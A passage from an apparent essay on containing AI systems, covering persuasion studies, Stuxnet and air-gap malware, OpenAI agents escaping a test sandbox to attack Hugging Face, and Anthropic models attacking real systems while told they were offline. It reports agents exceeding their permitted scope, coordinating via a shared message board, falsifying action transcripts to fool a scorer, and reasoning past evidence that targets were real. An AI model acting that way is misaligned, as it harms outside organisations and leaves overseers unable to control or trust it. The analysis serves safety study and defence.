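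When the listener was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well if it had been told about the listener, but no better than chance if it had not. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. When the listeners were people, o3 did better than human persuaders, but the difference was statistically significant only when o3 had been given information about the listener. Unlike the program, people could also be swayed by rhetoric, which worked without any detailed understanding of them.

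o3's difficulty was that it failed to find out what it needed by asking. A more capable model might ask better questions, and then withholding a gatekeeper's personal file would protect the gatekeeper less. Isolation does keep an AI away from years of emails and private messages, which reveal far more than age and party, and none of these experiments tested information of that depth. Withholding it costs little, so a laboratory has good reason to do so even if the benefit is small.

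The experiments varied only what a model knew about one listener, so they cannot show how persuasive an AI would be if its training had taught it little about people in general.

### Long messages and fast replies

Limiting how much an AI can write may protect a gatekeeper better than hiding personal details. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. One compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. They moved listeners' opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

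The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once. In a second experiment, the researchers limited a model to roughly human length and speed, and compared it with debaters who had since practised against the AI that beat them. The model and the debaters were equally persuasive, and the limits had reduced the model's persuasive effect by 4.2 points.

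A laboratory could impose the same limits on an isolated AI, and Yampolskiy's proposal for yes-or-no answers would be much stricter. But short, slow messages would make the AI less useful for most work. Even when held to human limits, a model was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and Yudkowsky, Tuxedage and Ra won their games typing at human speed.

### From changed opinions to an open box

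Moving someone's opinion on a political question by ten points is very different from getting a trained guard to break a rule. The participants in these studies had no duty to resist, no colleagues to consult and nothing to lose by changing their minds. The effect also faded with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2025 study a month later, between 36% and 42% of it remained. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, the advantage of a well-informed GPT-4 was not statistically significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions.

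Studies that measure what people do are somewhat closer to the gatekeeper's choice. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies in which a chatbot's manner changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave to charity. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, however, AI models raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. These donors gave up money, but unlike the gatekeeper, they had not been told to refuse.

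Training might make people harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had played through an exercise on how language models learn had 42% lower odds of giving in to a persuasive AI across three scenarios. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the participants were not guards. Still, it suggests that figures from untrained members of the public may overstate the risk with trained staff.

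A gatekeeper may not have to break a rule to let an AI out, though. Staff at an AI company examine a new model and decide whether it is safe enough to release. If the model persuades them that it is, they will release it in good faith and with full authority. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that misaligned AI systems could use persuasion to influence the people who audit them. A company can reduce that danger by leaving the decision to people who have not talked with the model, provided that their evidence does not consist mainly of what the model wrote about itself.

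## Stuxnet: malware that reached a plant with no internet connection

People can carry something dangerous across an air gap without knowing they have it, unlike a gatekeeper who talks to an AI and knows there is a decision to make. People probably unknowingly carried malware (harmful software) called Stuxnet into Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, where it reached control systems that had no internet connection.

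### What happened at Natanz

Iran's Natanz plant has thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the kind of uranium used in reactors and, in a much purer form, in bombs. The plant was an obvious target for Iran's opponents. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes earlier sabotage in which Iran's nuclear programme received mechanical and electrical equipment that somebody had tampered with. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, so a hacker abroad could not reach them directly.

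Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has openly admitted responsibility. It attacked the plant's controllers, small industrial computers that operate valves and motors. An early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It replayed the recording in a loop so that the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler version, which spun the centrifuges a third too fast for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and then sped them up again, which makes centrifuges vibrate and sometimes break.

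*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the number installed at the plant's peak. These machines already broke at rates of up to 10% a year, so Iran lost about as many in a short time as it would in a bad year. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same period. Langner thinks the attackers wanted to wear the machines out and confuse the engineers, and estimates that the attack set Iran's programme back by two years.

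Nobody has publicly established how Stuxnet got into the plant. Albright and colleagues thought it would have had to arrive on a removable drive from an infected computer. In Langner's account, the attackers infected the computers of contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's, and waited for them to bring their laptops and USB sticks to work. The 2009 version could copy itself onto USB sticks and between computers on the same network, so a single infected device might have been enough. Some press reports allege that a Dutch engineer deliberately installed infected equipment for an intelligence service.

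In 2007 somebody uploaded a copy of the early version to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Stuxnet came to light only in June 2010, when the Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda found the later version. By that September it had infected about 100,000 computers, more than half of them in Iran.

Langner thinks Natanz's contractors carried Stuxnet to their other clients, and that remote connections between company networks then took it abroad. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape on an engineer's laptop, because the infected controllers held only the code for attacking centrifuges and none for spreading. The attackers had no way to call it off. In August 2010, Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers they used to monitor and update Stuxnet, but it kept running without those servers,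 as the attackers had designed it to do.

### Why a complete air gap rarely lasts

Many industrial security engineers now call the air gap a myth, because even an isolated plant needs files from outside. A consultant may send new control software to fix a fault that keeps stopping production, or a software company may issue an urgent patch for the program that staff use to read their manuals. Without a network connection, somebody carries the files in on a USB stick or a laptop, which is just as easy to infect and harder to supervise. Siemens, which made the controllers that Stuxnet attacked, dropped its advice to use air gaps from its security notices in the years after the attack. Stefan Woronka, its director of industrial security services, told people to "forget the myth of the air gap".

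Sean McGurk, a former head of a US government cybersecurity centre, said that in hundreds of inspections of private companies, his team had never found a control network that was separate from the company's main network. On average they found 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases as many as 250.

McGurk's figures describe companies that had no air gap, whatever their managers believed, so they are evidence that air gaps are rare, not that they fail. Even some engineers who call the air gap a myth accept that the control systems of nuclear reactors may have real ones. Natanz is better evidence that air gaps can fail, because its control systems had no internet connection and people gave the malware another way in. Langner thinks anyone who responded to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps had misunderstood the attack. Firewalls and data diodes are little help if contractors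 carry infected laptops past them.

AI laboratories need outside software too, and the isolated environment that OpenAI used for tests in July 2026 had a permitted link.

### Seventeen sets of tools

Other attackers have also crossed air gaps. ESET (2021), a security company, reviewed all the publicly known malware built for air-gapped networks and counted 17 sets of tools, some created 15 years apart. All 17 attacked Windows computers, used USB drives to move data across the gap, and did some form of spying. Even Stuxnet collected information about its victims' engineering projects, according to SecurityWeek.

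Most of the tools work in much the same way. The attackers infect an ordinary online computer, often through an email attachment. When someone plugs a USB stick into that computer, the malware copies itself onto the stick. When someone later plugs the stick into the isolated computer, the malware infects it, either automatically through a flaw in Windows or when the user opens a disguised file. The malware then hides stolen documents on the stick, and the attackers receive them when the stick returns to the online computer. In rarer cases the attackers used no online computer, and someone on site apparently carried the stick deliberately.

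About half of the tools could only send data out. Their makers could not give them new orders once they had crossed the air gap, so the makers had to decide in advance what the tools would steal. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands.

There are probably more than 17 such tools. Security companies learn about new malware partly from reports that their products send automatically, and isolated computers don't send any. One of the tools, USBStealer, dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. An air gap can therefore hide an intrusion from the outsiders best placed to recognise it, and isolation may hide an AI's faults in a similar way.

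Attacks have continued since ESET's review. SC Media's *GoldenJackal threat group targets air-gapped government systems* reports that ESET found attacks on isolated machines at two government offices in Europe. CPO Magazine's *Suspected State-Backed APT Group Compromised Air-Gapped Systems in European Government* adds that the group, active in Europe since at least 2022, first infected USB drives that people would later plug into those machines.

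Researchers have also shown in the laboratory that unusual physical signals can carry data across an air gap, but ESET knew of no publicly documented attack that had used them.

### What an air gap still achieves

The same record also contains a good argument for isolation. ESET attributes all 17 sets of tools to advanced groups of the kind that governments typically sponsor or run, and none to the ordinary criminals who constantly attack connected companies. An attacker also has to wait for someone to carry a drive into the building, knowingly or not. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet could have taken months to get from the first infected computers to the controllers. Langner thought developing it required a government's resources, partly because its makers had to test it on working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas.

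However, much of that expense came from attacking the centrifuges, not from crossing the air gap. Damaging the machines without being noticed took far more knowledge than getting onto a USB stick. Langner expects later attackers to choose easier targets, such as power stations with standard equipment, and argues that they could manage without a government's resources. Nor can anyone calculate a failure rate for air gaps from ESET's count, because nobody knows how many attacks air gaps have prevented or discouraged.

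Many of the attacks exploited careless handling of USB drives, which operators can help prevent. ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports where possible, cleaning each drive before it goes into an isolated computer, and preventing programs from running directly from a drive. These measures would have disrupted many of the known tools, but they also add to the daily inconvenience of an air gap, which tempts people to get around it. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, who led the review, said a full air gap gives extra protection but is "not a silver bullet".

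### An attacker that starts inside

Stuxnet closely parallels one danger facing an isolated AI, that of outsiders getting in to steal its weights or give it harmful instructions. The parallel is looser for an AI trying to get out.

Stuxnet's makers had to get their code running inside the plant, whereas an AI would already be there. They also had to plan without seeing much of what was happening, and malware that cannot receive new orders can do only what its makers thought of beforehand. Langner describes the valve attack as so elaborate that any change at the plant might have made it useless, and Iran did later change the number of centrifuges in each group. An AI could notice such a change and adjust its plan, try another method when one failed, or wait months for somebody to be careless.

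In other ways an isolated AI would be worse off. The makers of the 17 tools had an infected computer or a person outside to collect whatever came out. An AI has no such helper unless somebody wants to assist it, so anything it hid on a USB stick would have to start running on a computer it had never examined. This is possible in principle, since Stuxnet used a Windows flaw that ran its code as soon as a user viewed the stick's contents.

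Size is another obstacle. Stuxnet took up about half a megabyte, while the weights of a leading AI model can take up hundreds of gigabytes and need powerful hardware to run. An AI could smuggle out a small program much more easily than a copy of itself. That program could still do damage without the AI's help, just as Stuxnet was built to work without help from its makers.

An AI's operators also know that it is there. Nobody at Natanz seems to have been looking for Stuxnet, but people running an untrusted AI can record its actions, inspect every file that leaves, and wipe the computer after each session. Such monitoring can still fail. The operators at Natanz saw replayed sensor readings because their data came through the controllers Stuxnet had taken over. People who monitor an AI need records that it cannot alter, which is one of the requirements Babcock and colleagues set for a container.

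### Would it hold against a very capable AI?

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their report for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that people may be able to build reliable safeguards even against a superintelligence, though they do not promise perfect containment. They reason that any AI must obey the limits of mathematics and physics, so engineers can design defences around those limits. Each defence should make an attack require more resources and increase the chance that people detect it.

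In their example, two people exchange a message that an AI wants to read. As the AI becomes more capable, they move their secret keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and adopt encryption that should resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so intelligence doesn't help the AI choose between them. To make it harder for the AI to manipulate people, Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to authorise an action, or giving each person only part of a secret.

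Critics reply that human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards RAND considers promising. Stuxnet got past an air gap, and an AI that can persuade someone to hand over a key doesn't need to break the encryption. The critics see no reason to expect a safeguard that fails against people to hold against something much more intelligent. They also doubt there would be time to test and strengthen defences around the world if AI improved quickly. They find the proposal to involve several people more promising, and they grant that defending the targets would have a great advantage if it worked, because it would protect against every dangerous AI, including one whose owner had not tried to isolate it.

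The comparison with Stuxnet is fairer for RAND's example than for an AI in a box, because RAND's AI is outside and trying to get in, as Stuxnet's makers were. The case gives Vermeer and Heitzenrater some support on cost, since the attack apparently took a government's resources. It gives them little support on detection, because Stuxnet was discovered three years after the upload to VirusTotal, by an antivirus company in another country.

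A more capable attacker would also find some of this work much easier. Stuxnet's makers had to discover or acquire unknown flaws in Windows, which might be easy for a very capable AI. They also needed real centrifuges for testing and somebody to enter the plant. Even a very intelligent AI would need these, although it might persuade people to provide them. A one-time pad is as strong against a superintelligence as against a person, as long as the key stays secret. An air gap offers no such guarantee, because people carry files across it, and a more capable AI could hide things in those files that nobody knows how to find.

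## OpenAI's isolated test environment, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The environment had a permitted link to an internal service for installing software. The agents found flaws in that service and reached the internet through it.

Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI itself, chiefly from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential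 details. The researchers had so much material that they left most of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable.

### What was closed and what was open

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular software weakness and retrieve a secret string, the flag, to prove that it got in. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant the agents to work separately.

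Every sandbox could reach Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its own servers to supply software packages. Artifactory could reach the internet to download those packages. OpenAI chose this arrangement partly for security, because the sandboxes would otherwise have had to contact public download sites directly. The environment was not air-gapped, although OpenAI (2026) called it "highly isolated" in its first statement on the incident.

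The link also connected the agents to one another. They shared login details, and Artifactory was not designed to hide one user's activity from another, so agents could leave notes there for one another. An air gap around the whole environment would have cut the route to the internet, but the agents could still have left notes in Artifactory.

OpenAI had also switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

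### From the first leak to disclosure

The agents had been getting out for weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an internal team notices the notes and some forbidden internet access |
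| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes Artifactory crash |
| 5–6 July | The security team rebuilds Artifactory and blocks the flaws it has found |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again by a different route |
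| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and starts stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

The agents got past the early July repair in less than two days. OpenAI had closed the flaws it knew about but kept the link, and the agents found another flaw. At Hugging Face they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. On 17 July, still unaware of its own part in the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. Meanwhile, the agents had returned to OpenAI's internal network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster.

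Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the figure of 700 was accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

These agents were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, but running more agents makes containment harder. If 10,000 agents each had an independent one-in-5,000 chance of finding a way out, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would succeed. With a message board, that one success could then help hundreds of others. Some agents ruined their own chances of completing a task to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have done.

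### Tasks that nobody could solve

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some probably have no solution, because not every weakness in a program can be exploited. OpenAI had also let some agents work on a problem for far longer than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board.

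Isolation had made some earlier tasks impossible. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. In other training tasks, agents succeeded by tampering with the systems around them, and training rewarded their success, which made tampering more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings particularly often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. This probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the internal research model.

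Isolation may therefore have made the model more likely to attempt something harmful, because it blocked legitimate ways to reach a goal while training rewarded illegitimate ones. This effect doesn't depend on how well an AI understands people. Developers can address it without connecting the model to the internet, by removing impossible tasks from training or by rewarding the model for reporting that a task is broken. OpenAI says it is now doing more of the latter.

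### What the agents learned online

Once online, some agents read the research paper on ExploitGym and its public code. The code let them work out the flags without doing the tasks. The paper describes a second check on whether an agent obtained the flag by exploiting the intended weakness, but OpenAI's version of the test lacked this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

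The agents spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. OpenAI's first statement described an attempt to steal the test's solutions from Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many already had their flags and were confident that their tasks were impossible. The attack did not improve their scores.

Internet access therefore gave the agents both a way to cheat and a mistaken reason to keep going. Without a connection, they would have had less opportunity to do harm and, in this case, less motive. However, the critics worry that isolation leaves an AI ignorant about people, which is different from not knowing how a test is scored.

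The agents' reasoning also suggests they understood what people would object to. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. A few refused to take part. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in.

Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and could not rule out subtler falsification that they had missed. The cases they saw were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. Even so, the environment had begun to fail at the second goal Babcock and colleagues set for containment, keeping testers' observations reliable.

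### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in late May and again on 27 June, but the tests continued. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or its significance. OpenAI attributes this partly to weaknesses in how staff passed on warnings. It has since set clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a test.

OpenAI's confidence in the sandbox probably contributed. It had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, and it believed its July repair had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The agents' odd behaviour could then look like a nuisance inside a secure sandbox, although their forbidden internet access should have raised doubts about whether it was secure.

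OpenAI also ran these tests without AI monitors, which it already used on many of its training runs to read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out as it works) and flag misconduct. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident. Still, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so a monitor would have had plenty of evidence to flag.

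OpenAI came close to complacency by running highly capable hacking models with reduced safeguards and no such monitoring, and relying on the sandbox to contain the results.

### How much the models' behaviour mattered

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. In some experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran the model with the instructions and surrounding software from its products. Those instructions include staying within bounds and avoiding harmful actions.

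The isolation was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the model's behavior. In the simple model of risk, the product setup reduced p, the chance of an attempt, but did not change q, the chance that an attempt succeeds. This also weakens the excuse that a hacking test has to be dangerous. A filter that blocks hacking would defeat the purpose of ExploitGym, but an instruction to attack only the assigned target probably would not.

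OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the incident. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would still have attacked. A single agent started the main message board, and others found it within hours.

### Stricter isolation and its cost

On 20 July, OpenAI cut off all outgoing network access from the research environment, and it later removed Artifactory from it altogether. By late August it was building a stricter system, which assumes that agents may take over any one part of it:

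- Risky or untrusted code has to run inside a separate virtual machine, which keeps it away from the computer underneath.
- Two independent sets of network controls restrict what it can reach, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster.
- It has no direct or indirect route to the internet, except for a controlled service that supplies saved web content for particular jobs.
- Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

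Before announcing its offline environments in October, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers. It reports that they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for isolated tasks to communicate. The tests were meant to find such weaknesses, but the results also suggest that even a carefully rebuilt barrier had some.

The changes delayed OpenAI's model development. The company paused part of the training of models it intended to release, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed its next model, Astra. OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Some of the cost and delay came from the investigation and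 from work on the models' behaviour, so isolation alone would have caused less of both.

OpenAI accepted these costs despite competition, but only after a public incident at another company.

### Did isolation fail, or was it never complete?

Marius Horatau, a security engineer, takes the second view. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that the agents shared a component that had network access, which made this an ordinary design failure. Browser engineers, for example, assume that attackers will eventually break the sandbox, so they add further defences to limit the damage. Jason Keirstead, a technology executive, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the agents did not need access to the package service. On this view, the incident is not evidence against a real air gap. Some of the experts Alspach interviewed now want one for tests of the most capable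 models.

The opposing view is that a leading company made a serious attempt at isolation and the models overcame it. The agents used previously unknown flaws in widely used commercial software. Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

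Horatau is right about the design. The agents got out through the one service that OpenAI had left open. OpenAI repaired that service but kept the link, and the agents got out through it again. An isolated system with a permitted link is only as secure as the software at the other end. Here, that software was a large program for distributing packages that was not designed to withstand thousands of skilled attackers.

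But even a better-designed sandbox may fail against a more capable model. OpenAI's validation could show only that nobody had found a way out so far. A more capable model might still find one, so the result became less reassuring with each new model. The danger was also foreseeable. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry (2026) points out that expert assessments and hacking tests had already led people to expect models to be capable of such an attack. A developer can reduce this problem by retesting the barrier with each new model before relying on it, as OpenAI now plans to do continuously. However, the model used in the test may be weaker than the next one the barrier has to contain.

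An air gap would have closed this route, because software copied in beforehand needs no live connection. But developers would have to predict which packages each task requires, and any they forgot could leave an agent with a task it could not complete. OpenAI's agents searched hardest for a way out in that situation, so a stricter barrier also calls for more carefully prepared tasks and models that stop when they are stuck.

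## Anthropic's tests: models told they were offline when they were not

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for similar cases. It found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told these models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake, so they had no barrier to defeat. The case is therefore most useful for studying how a model behaves when it is wrongly told that it is offline.

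### A connection that nobody knew was open

Irregular, a security company, builds simulated company networks in which AI developers test how well their unreleased models can hack. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises set in a fictional scenario, in which a model had to break into a target and find a hidden flag. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI had been running, had the same goal, and in both tests the models ran without the usual filters against hacking.

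Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the instructions told Claude its environment was a simulation with no internet access, but that it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) cites a source who said that such tests typically did allow internet access, and that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations for a model in 48 to 72 hours. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said that staff had not configured the isolation controls and cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

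The instructions did not state which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Only the statement that there was no internet access implied a limit, because without internet access, every system Claude could reach would have to be part of the exercise. That statement was false, so nothing in the instructions ruled out attacks on outsiders' systems.

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs and, within a day or so, found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, it found a fourth that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours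 of active work. The count excludes an incident in which UK government testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

The first search found six bad runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading a hundred random transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing one. Irregular says the trouble usually began hundreds of steps into a run, in logs already full of the hacking that the test required. The earliest incident was in January 2026, so the fault went unnoticed for about half a year. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed anything either.

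### What each model took to be real

| Model | How it described the outside systems | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | It used up its allowance of text |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Real, but included in the exercise | Broke into a company's service and took user data | In the most aggressive run, the service stopped responding |
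| Mythos 5 | A simulation | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet | Broke into one company's systems | It recognised the company as real and stopped |

Three of the four incidents began when a model got stuck, much as OpenAI's agents had. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the fictional company before it found a real one with nearly the same name. The internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the test, but another setup fault had disabled the command to end it. The model tried to give up seven more times.

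Early on, Mythos 5 came close to concluding that it was online. It reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed the concern, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity, although they were genuine. It also took the year shown by the computers around it, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as part of the simulation.

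The mistake about the date probably comes from how language models learn. A model's knowledge ends where its training text ends, so the true date is always later than the latest events it knows about. Instead of allowing for this gap, Mythos 5 treated it as a sign that something was wrong with its surroundings. In one of Anthropic's later tests, a model similarly argued that the real internet would show certificates from 2025. Critics of isolation worry about this kind of stale knowledge, but Mythos 5 was online and could have investigated. Anthropic found that it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

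The internal research model did investigate whether it was on the real internet, but it reached the wrong answer. One security certificate exactly matched the genuine one, which suggested that the connection was real. But a well-known public file store was missing, and some replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet and that the machines near its target belonged to other competitors in the exercise. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped attacking it.

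In the other five runs, the models were instead wrong about what they had permission to attack. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website with real users, but assumed that it was allowed to attack the site because it could reach it and the name matched. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, and assumed that the machines it found belonged to the exercise. The models could have learned what they were allowed to attack from a list of permitted targets, but not from more information about the outside world.

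### A reasonable mistake or a convenient one

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. Hacking tests often include realistic details, so a lifelike target does not prove that a test has reached real systems, and Anthropic itself had told the models they were offline. On this account, the models did roughly what the exercise asked.

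A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still partly blamed the setup but added two faults in the models. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of the July explanation. It now blamed biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when that could cause harm). It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

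The change is based largely on resampling experiments, in which researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edit what the model has just seen, and have the model continue from there many times. If a false belief caused the attack, evidence against that belief should make the attack less common.

Signs that the internet was real mostly did not change what Mythos 5 did. Researchers added these signs just before the point where the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. In one replay it wrote that the site looked either real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing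 by the original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

Researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real when taking about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the real internet, but it interpreted the evidence differently in the middle of a task.

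The internal research model looked better in July because it had stopped by itself, but that may have been luck. When researchers replayed the run from the moment where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It never stopped when they replaced the real company's name with a made-up one, and it always stopped when they wrote into its reasoning that the target was real.

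Opus 4.7 showed a third pattern. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model already accepted that. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the share of replays in which the model accessed the system from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining access was reading. A firm instruction from the person running the test reduced the share to zero.

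These results count heavily against the July explanation for Mythos 5, which conceded that its target might be real and carried on. Its belief still mattered, though, because both Mythos 5 and the internal research model turned away from a target once they had no doubt it was real. They seem to have needed near-certainty that a system was real before leaving it alone, whereas a careful person would have held off unless it was almost certainly fake. At one point researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Even if 5% was right, a thousand decisions to attack at those odds would include about 50 attacks on real systems.

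The experiments have weaknesses. Most replays began partway through a run in which the model was already misbehaving, so it may simply have continued the pattern. Other AI models graded most of the answers. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools for reading a model's internal state gave some signs of unspoken doubts, but Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently.

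A model's mistaken account of its surroundings can also mislead the people and programs that monitor it. Anthropic used one of its AI monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, to review the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. A human gatekeeper who relied on an AI's account of its actions could make the same error, even if the AI was not trying to persuade anyone.

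### Repeating the test with newer models

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to see how often its models would misbehave. In one, a model could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted area. Researchers counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. A second set consisted of ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox.

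| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

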